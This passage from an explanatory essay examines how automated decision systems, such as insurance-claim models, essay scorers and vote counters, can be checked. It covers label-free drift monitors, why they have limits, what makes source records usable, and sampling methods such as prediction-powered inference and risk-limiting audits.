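The researchers tested D3M on three public datasets in which the new data were known to make models less accurate. One contains heart disease records from different hospitals. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of small photographs collected to resemble an older set, and Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. The table gives the percentage of batches in which the monitor detected the change. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, has to keep the training data and retrain models during monitoring.

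| Dataset | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 100 cases | D3M, 200 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38 | 25 | 69 | 93 | 99 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40 | 45 | 74 | 91 | 99 | 83 |
| Camelyon17 | 89 | 93 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 96 |

D3M detected nearly every change when it had 200 cases. With 50, it did worse than Detectron on two of the three datasets, and its results on the heart data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

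These figures probably overstate the method's performance. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs in which D3M raised false alarms on fewer than 10 per cent of unchanged batches, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. A hospital could apply the same filter before putting the monitor into use. But the researchers also chose the settings that detected the most known deteriorations, and a hospital monitoring for an unknown failure has no such examples to tune on. A poor choice of settings can make D3M flag every batch.

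The team also tested D3M on a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 internal medicine patients at seven hospitals. They trained the model on data from before the middle of 2017 and followed it in half-year steps to the end of 2021. The death rate varied between about 3 and 4.5 per cent over the later periods, but the model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the methods it was compared with. In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8 per cent died, and gradually mixed in patients over 85, of whom 7.8 per cent died. Performance dropped clearly, and D3M and all the other methods detected the change. The test over time is more informative, because somebody at a hospital would usually notice if its patients shifted from young adults to people over 85.

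### Monitoring case by case

An insurer that ran D3M every week with α at 0.10 could expect about five false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Waiting for larger batches would reduce the number of tests but delay detection. Amoukou and colleagues designed their method for continuous use, so that the limit on false alarms applies to the whole period of operation.

One method trains a second model, the error estimator, to predict how wrong the main model will be on each case. It then uses labelled old data to choose a cut-off for the predicted error that separates most of the badly wrong cases from the rest. The program counts the share of new cases above the cut-off, then subtracts the share of false positives measured on the old data and a margin for chance that remains valid however often the result is checked. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the old share of correctly flagged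 bad cases plus a similar margin and any tolerance the operator has set.

The limit on false alarms holds if cases with a high predicted error but a low actual error do not become more common. This condition can fail, for instance if the insurer gains many customers whose claims look difficult but are not. In the experiment with artificial shifts, the method detected 83 per cent of the harmful ones, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67 per cent, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false.

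Naturally occurring shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained models to predict income from US census data for one state in 2014 and applied them to other states and years. Only 2 per cent of the alarms were false, but the method detected 48 per cent of the harmful shifts. The researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the shifts it missed probably raised the error only slightly. When the method detected a shift, it needed about 430 cases on average to do so.

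### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the insurer receives 100,000 claims in September. The model pays 88,000, including 25,000 for physiotherapy, and rejects 12,000. In world A, the contract is the same as before and the model is right on 95,000 claims, including all those for physiotherapy, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. In world B, a new contract excludes physiotherapy from 1 September, but patients and clinics have not noticed and send exactly the same claims. The model still pays the 25,000 physiotherapy claims, now wrongly, so its accuracy is only 70 per cent.

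Every age, date, amount, decision and confidence score is identical in the two worlds, so any calculation on this data gives the same result in both. If it estimates the accuracy at *a* per cent, it is wrong by |95 − *a*| points in world A and |70 − *a*| points in world B. These two errors add up to at least 25 points, so at least one of them is 12.5 points or more. Adding randomness to the calculation does not help, because a method with a 90 per cent chance of raising an alarm in world B has the same chance in world A, where nothing has changed. Collecting more unlabelled claims or training a hundred more models on last year's decisions would not help either.

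D3M rules out world B by assuming that the correct answers follow the same rule as before. The error estimator would flag the same claims in both worlds, because it was trained on old mistakes and the model used to be right about physiotherapy. In Bajaj's terms, the blindness is structural as long as the insurer looks only at the claims and the model's output.

A model's accuracy on new data is the average, over the new inputs *x*, of the probability that its answer to *x* is correct. Unlabelled data reveal the inputs and the model's answers but not P(*y* | *x*), the probability that *y* is the correct answer to *x*. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the model, its accuracy can be determined only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about how the data have changed are together enough to determine P(*y* | *x*).

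Even when a change in the inputs is visible, its effect on accuracy depends on its cause. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have flu, and that 90 per cent of those with flu have a cough, as do 30 per cent of the others. A model that diagnoses flu in all patients with a cough, and only in them, is right for 80 per cent of patients. Later, the share of patients with a cough rises from 60 to 84 per cent. This could be because some people without a cough now phone a helpline instead of coming in. Patients with a cough are then as likely to have flu as before, as are those without one, and the model's accuracy falls to 77 per cent. Or an outbreak could have raised the share of patients with flu to 90 per cent, in which case accuracy rises to 88 per cent. Garg and colleagues give a similar example in symbols and show that a method which is right about one kind of change will be wrong about the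 other. Both changes can also happen at once, or together with a broken data field, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* warns that estimates which allow for only one cause can then be inaccurate.

Related results exist for domain adaptation, the problem of training a model for a new population without labels from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even when P(*y* | *x*) stays the same and the old and new inputs are similar, success also requires that some model of the chosen type do well on both populations. The paper also shows that a common remedy, giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another that looks the same to the learner. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) adds that even under very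 strong assumptions, the amount of data required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, though in some settings most of that data can be unlabelled.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concerns models that give a short list of possible answers, with a guarantee that the list will usually contain the right one. Its proof constructs two populations with the same inputs but different correct answers. Any method without labels must behave identically on both. The proof does not rule out guarantees under assumptions that restrict how the new population may differ from the old one.

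### Why use them anyway?

World B is an extreme case, because the new contract left no trace in the claims. In practice, patients might soon hear of it and send fewer physiotherapy claims, which a comparison of inputs could detect. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that when labels arrive one to six months late, a combination of statistical signals can reliably detect deterioration in the meantime. It accepts that no method without labels can detect a change in P(*y* | *x*) that leaves the inputs unchanged. Partial coverage is still useful to an operator who would otherwise know nothing for six months.

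D3M also needs little computing time. Preparing it took less than an hour in each experiment, apart from the search for good settings, and afterwards it only has to run new cases through the model. A program can score every claims file on the day it arrives, even at 100,000 files a month, which is more than any claims handler could read.

These scores can help the insurer decide which files a person should read. When Amoukou and colleagues applied their cut-offs to changed data, usually at least three-quarters of the flagged cases had large errors, and the flagged cases included between 40 and 90 per cent of all large errors. The estimators achieved this even though they were poor at predicting the exact size of an error. In world B, however, the same scores would send the handler to the wrong files, because the model is confident about physiotherapy claims and so none of them would be flagged.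 The insurer would also need a person to read some claims chosen at random.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a model's predictions as substitute labels for the many cases that nobody has read, and corrects the resulting estimate with a small number of true labels. Suppose the insurer's estimated error rate, based on the predictions, is 5 per cent in both worlds, and a handler reads 200 random claims. If the estimate is right, about 10 of them should be wrong. In world A she finds about 10, so the estimate stays at 5 per cent. In world B she finds about 60, an error rate 25 percentage points higher than predicted, so the corrected estimate is 30 per cent.

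## What kind of record can a machine's output be checked against?

In July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state's annual tests did not fit their essays, which a computer program had marked. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked three of the essays. She judged one score to be off by one point and another by two, and she gave 6 out of 7 to a third essay that had received 0. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reported on Boston.com that September that the state eventually counted about 1,400 wrong scores among 750,000 essays, just under 0.2 per cent.

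The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) blamed a temporary technical issue, which it did not explain in its statement. It said the errors affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That average is inconsistent with the total, because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district. A typical district may have had one or two affected students, and a few others far more.

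The teacher told the principal and district leaders in mid-July, and DESE said it resolved the problem in early August. Boston.com places the teacher's report within the "discrepancy period", when districts can question preliminary results. But DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) lists the release of those results on 6 August and the discrepancy period from 6 to 11 August. Lowell may have seen its essays earlier than the schedule suggests, or one of the dates may be wrong. The scheduled period lasted only four working days, during the summer holidays, and DESE would not review later reports. A teacher who first compared essays with scores in September would have been too late to change the official results.

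People were already checking some of the program's work. According to DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the program gives the first score in grades 3 to 8, and trained people then also score 10 per cent of the essays. In grade 10, the program and a person each score every essay. If the errors were all in grades 3 to 8 and the 10 per cent was chosen at random, people should have read about 140 of the wrongly scored essays. DESE did not explain in its statement why this raised no alarm.

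The errors may have been lost among ordinary disagreements. If people read 70,000 essays and normally differed from the program by at least a point on one in five, there would be 14,000 disagreements, and another 140 would barely change the total. A rule requiring someone to investigate every gap of four points or more would have caught an essay that the program scored 0 and a person scored 6. Another possibility is that the fault occurred after the human check, or in batches the check did not cover. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10 per cent of essays may not be enough. Checking more would help if the affected batches had been missed, but not if people had already given the right scores and nobody acted on the difference.

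ClassCloud (2026), the newsletter of an AI company that writes for school districts, adds that Crocker-Roberge read nearly 1,000 essays and found that the program deducted points when children quoted the passage without quotation marks. This account is second-hand. A scoring pattern like this would not usually be a temporary fault.

The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) describes a trial before launch in which the program rescored nearly 400,000 answers and met the state's criteria on nearly all measures. Those results could not have ruled out a temporary fault years later. The teacher in Lowell could spot the problem by comparing the essay with its score. In 2026, families could for the first time see preliminary results online before the statewide release, according to Boston 25 News' *New MCAS results show gains in math,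 declines in English and science* (2026). That lets many more people question a score, but a parent who sees only a 0, without the essay, cannot tell whether the child deserved it.

### Software independence

*On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposes a test for whether the result from a US voting machine can be checked without trusting its software. A system has *software independence* if an undetected bug or alteration in its software "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". Rivest (2008), in a later paper with the same title, sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". The software may contain undiscovered mistakes, as long as evidence outside it would show that the result was wrong.

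Rivest suggests imagining an opponent who can secretly replace all the software. Suppose 520 of 1,000 voters choose candidate A, and the opponent's program gives those votes to B. A paperless touch-screen machine can display A to the voter and store B in its memory. Because the machine keeps no other record, every recount will give those 520 votes to B. If the voters instead mark paper ballots and feed them into a scanner, the scanner can still report the wrong winner, but a hand count of the ballots will find 520 votes for A.

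*Strong software independence* also requires that officials can correct the error without rerunning the election. A paper record that legally counts as the ballot makes this possible. If the law accepts the paper only as a sign that something went wrong, the system is weakly software independent, and voters may have to return to the polls. Rivest and Wack mention a voting system that could hold only 3,000 votes, not the 10,000 officials expected. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election.

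Saved exam answers allow the same kind of correction. Massachusetts rescored the affected essays without asking any child to retake the test. The Texas Tribune reported in 2026 that experts in Texas had re-read short typed answers and given about 27,200 students more credit. A spokesman gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". The state said its automated scoring engine had not marked these answers, so saving answers also makes it possible to correct scores that the engine did not assign.

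Rivest and Wack considered alternatives to a paper record. Officials can cast test votes on a few machines on election day, but a fault found this way does not show whether the real result is wrong, and malicious code might detect the test. Another proposal was to send each vote to a second electronic system from a different supplier. They advised against this because the voter would still depend on software in both.

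Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, tried to state the definition of software independence mathematically and found several gaps. If the definition is read literally, a system that rejects every result would satisfy it, because such a system never accepts a wrong one. The definition also doesn't specify which checks count. An error may be detectable with an expensive forensic method but not with the checks that the law permits and officials can afford.

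In their example of a weak check, auditors recount all the scanned images but compare only one randomly chosen paper ballot with its scan. If the software has altered 2 per cent of the scans, which could decide a close election, the auditors have a 2 per cent chance of noticing. The system still meets the original definition because the change is detectable, although Rivest added in passing that the chance of detection should be high enough.

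Jamroga and colleagues therefore use two worst-case probabilities: the chance that the checks reject a correct result and the chance that they accept a wrong one. If the two add up to less than 1, the system is "loosely" software independent. The limit is 1 because checks that ignore the evidence and reject at random with probability *p* would reject a correct result with probability *p* and accept a wrong one with probability 1 − *p*. A full hand count of trustworthy ballots brings both probabilities to zero. A tie that the software breaks at random is harder to check, since one draw cannot show whether the odds were fair, but a public coin toss avoids that problem.

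A system can also meet the definition when nobody performs any check. Jamroga and colleagues distinguish between a system that people can verify and an election that somebody has verified. The definition also does not specify who must be able to check the result. In another of their examples, one trusted official counts the ballots in private, compares the total with the scanner's and announces the result if they match. This procedure is software independent because the definition assumes that the people involved behave properly. But if the official lies, no voter or candidate can prove it.

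### When the accuser holds the records

The British Post Office accused sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, over false discrepancies produced by its Horizon software. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should have, and the sub-postmaster counted how much it did have. Even an accurate count could show a shortfall if the calculation was wrong. If Horizon recorded a £500 deposit twice, it added £1,000 to the branch's cash total instead of £500, and an honest sub-postmaster appeared to be £500 short. The customer's receipt or the bank's own records could have revealed the error, but only if the sub-postmaster knew which of thousands of transactions to ask about.

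Fujitsu, which supplied and ran Horizon, kept an archive of detailed transaction data. The Post Office could order extracts, but had to pay extra if it exceeded the yearly limit in its contract. Sub-postmasters could not search the archive. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the evidence defendants needed. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for Horizon data before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

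In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021). It held that these prosecutions had depended on Horizon's data and that the Post Office had failed to properly investigate the system's reliability or disclose what it knew.

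In the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept insisting that Horizon's data were accurate. Earlier access to the archive would have helped the defendants, for instance by showing duplicate entries. But Horizon had produced the archive too, so the archive could not always show what had happened at the counter.

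### What a usable record needs

A source record should come from outside the system under test, or exist before that system runs. For example, a pupil writes an essay before the program scores it, and a voter marks a ballot before the scanner reads it. A typed essay is a less certain record because, if the testing software loses a paragraph, both the scoring program and a human reader receive the shortened text, and only the pupil could notice. Rivest and Wack dealt with the equivalent problem in voting machines by requiring voters to check the paper record.

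The records also have to be complete. Even if every ballot is genuine, auditors cannot tell whether any are missing unless they know how many people voted. Rivest therefore objects to electronic voter registers that keep no paper record of each person who came. An insurer that keeps invoices only for disputed claims has a similar gap. Each record must also contain the facts that decide the case. An invoice without a treatment date would not have helped find the insurer's fault.

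Nobody should be able to change the record unnoticed. Rivest and Wack propose storing it where the voting system cannot alter it, such as on paper or another medium that accepts data only once. Jamroga and colleagues point out that paper ballots are still poor evidence if someone could have replaced or added to them, so officials also need to record who has had custody of the ballot boxes.

How long to keep a record depends on how long a failure can go unnoticed. The insurer's fault began on 1 March and was discovered on 1 September. If the insurer deletes scanned invoices after 90 days, only those from June onwards are left. It can find and pay the people it wrongly refused in the summer, but it has lost the evidence for about 4,500 wrong refusals in March, April and May.

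Someone must also have the right and the time to read the record. Texas school districts can ask for a person to rescore a test, but they pay $50 if the score does not change. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that they made 64,489 such requests for reading tests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier. After review, the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores, of which a computer had originally given 58 per cent and people the other 42 per cent.

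The Texas figures do not provide an error rate for the computer, because districts chose which tests to submit. Some picked students just below the next performance level, where a point or two could improve a school's rating. People also score the answers that the program marks as low-confidence, so the human-scored and computer-scored answers differ in difficulty. A Texas Education Agency study of a random sample found that scoring met all its criteria for every question in spring 2024. That can be true even if thousands of students have a good case for a higher score.

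Finally, the person checking a decision must be able to match it to its record. In one of Jamroga and colleagues' examples, each scan has a link to its paper ballot, so auditors can compare the two. Without such links, someone who re-marked 1,000 anonymous essays might find that the average score was too low but could not tell which children deserved more points. For an insurance claim, the link should also lead to the contract in force on the treatment date, or the checker may judge the claim by the wrong rules.

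### Logs and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that evaluate what students have learned. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must also monitor how the system performs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

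Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Under the article, they should also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Article 72 requires the provider to plan how it will monitor the system after sale, and to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use.

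Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

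A log of a system's outputs is not a source record. If an essay-scoring program logs "essay 4127: 0 out of 7", the entry shows that the program gave a zero, but not whether the essay deserved one. Also logging the inputs would help in the Massachusetts case, where the input was the essay itself, but not in the insurer's case, where the input was the wrong date.

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies the purpose of the logs but not their contents. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, it sets a minimum that includes the input data for any search that leads to a match. The minimum does not cover the input when a search finds nothing, so an auditor relying on such a log could check for false matches but not for people the system missed.

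The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a silent failure. On the day the insurer's claims handler found the wrong date, a company that kept its logs for exactly six months would have been about to delete the first logs made after the update. Article 72 could lead to better evidence, since performance is hard to measure without some correct answers, but it does not require anyone to read the source records to get them.

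### Privacy, deletion and cost

Source records often hold far more personal information than the decisions based on them. A rejected claim is a single database entry, but the invoice behind it may reveal a diagnosis. One response is to show reviewers only what they need. A person re-marking an essay does not need the child's name, and an auditor can match a ballot to its scan without knowing who cast it. This works less well for medical files, since a rare illness and a date may be enough to identify someone. The insurer can still limit who opens the files and log each access. Some privacy risk remains, but a patient who has lost money because of a wrong date may prefer that a claims handler read the invoice.

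The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts how long organisations may keep personal data. They may hold it in identifiable form only as long as their purpose requires, and Article 17 gives people a right to have it erased in certain circumstances. Neither rule sets a single deadline. Checking decisions and handling appeals can be a legitimate purpose, so an insurer can justify keeping data after the time for appeals has passed. Article 17 exempts data needed for legal claims, and Article 18 can oblige an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if the person concerned needs it for such a claim. But someone who does not know that a decision was wrong is unlikely to ask for this, so the ordinary retention period has to be long enough for errors to emerge.

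Storage is cheap for text and scanned documents. If an essay takes up 10 kilobytes, all 750,000 Massachusetts essays fit into 7.5 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. At half a megabyte per scan, the insurer's 100,000 monthly claims would take up 600 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Backups and security cost extra, and continuous video or sensor data can require much more space. An operator could keep all the video or sensor data for a few months and a random sample for longer. The sample would help estimate the system's error rate, but it would probably not contain the record that a particular person needed to contest a decision.

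Having people read the records costs much more than storing them. The Texas Education Agency told reporters that having people score every essay would take four to five times as many scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, and delay the results. Few organisations that adopted automated scoring to save money will pay people to read everything again.

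## How many records must people check, and which ones?

People rarely need to read every record, because a random sample can show how high the error rate could plausibly be. Suppose a claims handler reads *n* of the insurer's decisions, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 records without a mistake, the handler can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3 per cent, and after 300, that it is below 1 per cent. The limit is almost the same whether she drew the 300 from 100,000 claims or from 10 million. All these calculations assume that she judges each record correctly.

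Most systems always make some mistakes, so an operator often wants to know whether the error rate has risen. If the usual rate is *p*₀ and the operator wants to detect a rise to *p*₁, the number of records needed is about

*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, *n* is about 390. The handler would expect to find about 8 mistakes in 390 records at the old rate and about 16 at the new one, and she would raise the alarm at 13 or more. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per cent takes nearly 1,400 records. If the insurer has to estimate its usual rate from an earlier sample of the same size, even detecting the rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes about 900 records from each period.

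### Rare faults and where to look for them

After the billing update, one in nine of the insurer's rejections was wrong. A handler who reads 26 random rejections has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong rejection. Only 1.5 per cent of all the month's decisions were wrong because of the update, so if she draws from all claims, she needs to read 199 to have the same chance of finding one of these errors.

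The wrong essay scores in Massachusetts were much rarer, at about 1,400 in 750,000. People would have to read about 1,600 randomly chosen essays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one that was wrongly scored, which is still far fewer than the state's routine human check covered.

A checker can read far fewer records if the errors are concentrated in a small group that she can identify. Suppose the 1,400 wrong scores all came from a new version of the scoring program, which marked only 15,000 of the essays. About 9 per cent of that version's scores would be wrong, so reading 31 of those essays would give her a 95 per cent chance of finding a wrong score. Even if the program had gone through ten versions that year, checking 31 essays from each would require only 310 essays.

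Score bands can work in the same way. If 30,000 essays received a zero and 1,000 of those zeros were wrong, reading 89 zeros would be enough. Zeros are a sensible place to start because a wrong zero does a pupil a lot of harm and is usually easy to recognise.

Dividing the records into groups does not help much by itself. Suppose the essays went through the program in 150 batches of 5,000, and all the wrong scores were in one batch. In that batch 28 per cent of the scores would be wrong, so checking ten of its essays would probably reveal a wrong score. But the checker does not know which batch it is, so she would have to check ten essays from every batch. That makes 1,500, barely fewer than the 1,600 in a simple random sample. Grouping saved her work in the example with ten versions because a tenth of the essays she checked came from the faulty version, which had marked only 2 per cent of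 all the essays.

A sample that over-represents some groups gives a misleading overall error rate unless the checker corrects for it. If she reads 100 essays from the new version and 100 from the rest, and finds nine wrong scores, all from the new version, the raw error rate is 4.5 per cent. That is far too high, because the new version accounts for only 2 per cent of all essays. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all essays gives 2 per cent × 9 per cent, or 0.18 per cent.

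### The cases a model passes over

Many organisations use a model to select cases for people to examine, then judge the model by those cases alone. Suppose the insurer has a second model for detecting fraud. Each month it flags 2,000 of the 100,000 claims, and investigators find fraud in 1,200 of them, or 60 per cent. If 0.5 per cent of the 98,000 claims it cleared are also fraudulent, the model has missed 490 fraudulent claims and caught 71 per cent of the total. Now suppose fraudsters learn a new method, and the share of fraud among cleared claims rises to 2 per cent. The model then misses 1,960 fraudulent claims and catches only 38 per cent, but investigators still find fraud in 60 per cent of the claims it flags.

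To detect this, somebody has to read cleared claims, and a small sample is not enough. If 0.5 per cent of cleared claims are fraudulent, reading 100 gives only a 39 per cent chance of finding one. Reading 598 raises the chance to 95 per cent. If the handler reads 100 and finds no fraud, there could still be as many as about 2,900 missed cases a month by the rule of three, in which case the model would be catching only 29 per cent of all fraud.

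She could concentrate on claims that scored just below the cut-off, where missed fraud is often more common. But a broken data field or a new kind of fraud can give a fraudulent claim a very low score, so she should also read some of the lowest-scoring claims.

### Checking again and again

False alarms accumulate over monthly samples just as they do over weekly runs of D3M. If each month's test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Retesting a growing sample each time records are added causes the same problem.

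In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used a simulation to show that repeated checking can cause too many false alarms. They generated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 random values and calculated an ordinary lower confidence limit for the average, which should be wrong 10 per cent of the time. It met that target when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as the data came in, the share of sequences with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10 per cent. A traditional remedy is to divide the permitted 10 per cent among all the tests, but this makes each test stricter, so real changes take longer to detect.

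Their own method uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, however often somebody looks. Before the model goes into use, the operator calculates an upper limit *U* on its error rate from labelled cases. After each new label, the operator calculates a lower limit *L*ₜ on the error rate since then. With ε for the largest acceptable rise, the program raises an alarm when

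*L*ₜ > *U* + ε.

If *U* and the whole series of lower limits each have a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. This holds even if the data keep changing, as long as the average error rate since the start stays within the tolerance.

The drawback is that the test ignores small increases. In one of the simulations, with 1,000 labelled cases, *U* was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, and ε added another 5 points. An insurer with those settings and a measured error rate of 2 per cent would get an alarm only once the new rate was demonstrably above 9.5 per cent. A larger starting sample and a smaller ε would allow it to detect less severe faults, but would require more labels.

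Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried the method on a neural network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the several ways they distorted the images, only moving the digit within the picture consistently raised an alarm, although a person could still read it easily. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm. The method needs true labels, though they can arrive late. Amoukou and colleagues built on it to make a monitor that needs no labels.

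A long good record can delay the alarm, because the test uses the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose the model is wrong on 2 per cent of the first 2,000 labelled cases and 10 per cent of later ones. The average passes 5 per cent only after another 1,200 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test with every case and raising an alarm when any test does. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a probability δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average wait for one across all the tests is at least 1/δ cases. With δ at 5 per cent, that minimum is only 20 cases, so an operator who wants it to be 10,000 needs a δ of 0.01 per cent. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses a related method, which has a shorter expected detection delay when the rise in error is larger.

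### A few human labels and many machine ones

A language model can read every claims file and judge whether the decision was right, but its judgements may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference*, the basis of the risk monitoring described earlier, corrects that bias with a few human labels. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues introduced it in the journal *Science* in 2023. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the correction a "rectifier". For an average, such as an error rate, the estimate is

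θ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ⱼ − *f*(*x*ⱼ)).

The first sum runs over the *N* cases that only the machine has read, and *f*(*x*) is its judgement, 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The second sum runs over the *n* cases that a person has also read, and *y* is the person's judgement.

Suppose the language model marks 6 per cent of 100,000 decisions as wrong, and a handler reads another 400 chosen at random. Among these, she finds 12 wrong decisions that the model marked as right and 4 right decisions that it marked as wrong. The correction is (12 − 4)/400, or 2 percentage points, which raises the estimated error rate to 8 per cent.

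The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 2.0 points. The handler's 400 judgements alone would also have given an estimate of 8 per cent, but with a margin of 2.7 points. She would have had to read about 740 claims to narrow it to 2.0. The method saves work because it uses her judgements only to measure how often the machine is wrong, and the machine's judgements usually match hers.

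If the handler and the machine disagree too often, using the machine's judgements widens the margin of error. With 40 disagreements in the 400 claims and the same 8 per cent estimate, the margin would be 3.1 points, wider than without the machine. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic therefore developed a version called PPI++, which weights the machine's judgements by how useful they are. The human labels also have to come from the same period and population as the other claims. If the handler had read last year's claims, her correction would miss anything that went wrong this year.

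Much of the recent work concerns the evaluation of AI models, where human judgement costs far more than machine judgement. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues on doing this at the lowest cost, and a 2026 paper by Ashouritaklimi and colleagues on "active testing". Active methods give the cases most worth reading a higher chance of selection, then weight each result in inverse proportion to that chance. A claim with a 1 in 10 chance of selection therefore counts as ten claims. Every claim must have some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out part of the population.

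Social scientists have adopted the idea too. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), who combine answers from human subjects with a language model's predictions of those answers. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for researchers who need to know in advance how many labels to collect.

### Auditing an election

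Election officials in the United States use sequential sampling to check the results from vote-counting machines. In a *risk-limiting audit*, people examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported winner actually lost. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes two simple versions.

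A *ballot-polling audit* checks a random sample of ballots, much as an opinion poll samples voters. Suppose the machines reported 55 per cent for candidate A and 45 per cent for B, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. The auditors set a number *T* to 1, then multiply it by 1.08 for each sampled vote for A and by 0.92 for each vote for B. These factors are 54/50 and 46/50, so *T* measures how much better the sample fits a 54 per cent share for A than a tie. Using 54 instead of 55 allows for small errors in the reported share. The audit stops when *T* passes 19.8, and the auditors begin a full hand count if *T* falls below about 0.01.

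If A actually has 55 per cent, this takes an average of about 630 ballots with the one-point allowance and 610 without it. Lindeman and Stark give 480 for a 10 per cent risk limit.

In a *comparison audit*, the auditors check each ballot they draw against the machine's record of that ballot. If B really won, the machine's errors created the whole 10-point margin. Counting a vote for B as a vote for A moves the margin by two votes, so the machine must have misread at least 5 per cent of ballots. By the rule of three, finding no errors in about 60 ballots would make that implausible. Lindeman and Stark's method, which allows for some errors in the sample, gives about 62. Each ballot on which the machine overstated A's lead by one vote adds about 14 ballots to the required sample, and each overstatement of two votes adds about 70.

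The difference between the two methods grows as the margin of victory shrinks. This table uses Lindeman and Stark's 10 per cent risk limit and assumes that every ballot has a valid vote and the machines made no errors.

| Winner's share | Margin | Ballots to poll, on average | Ballots to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10 points | 480 | 48 |
| 52% | 4 points | 3,860 | 120 |

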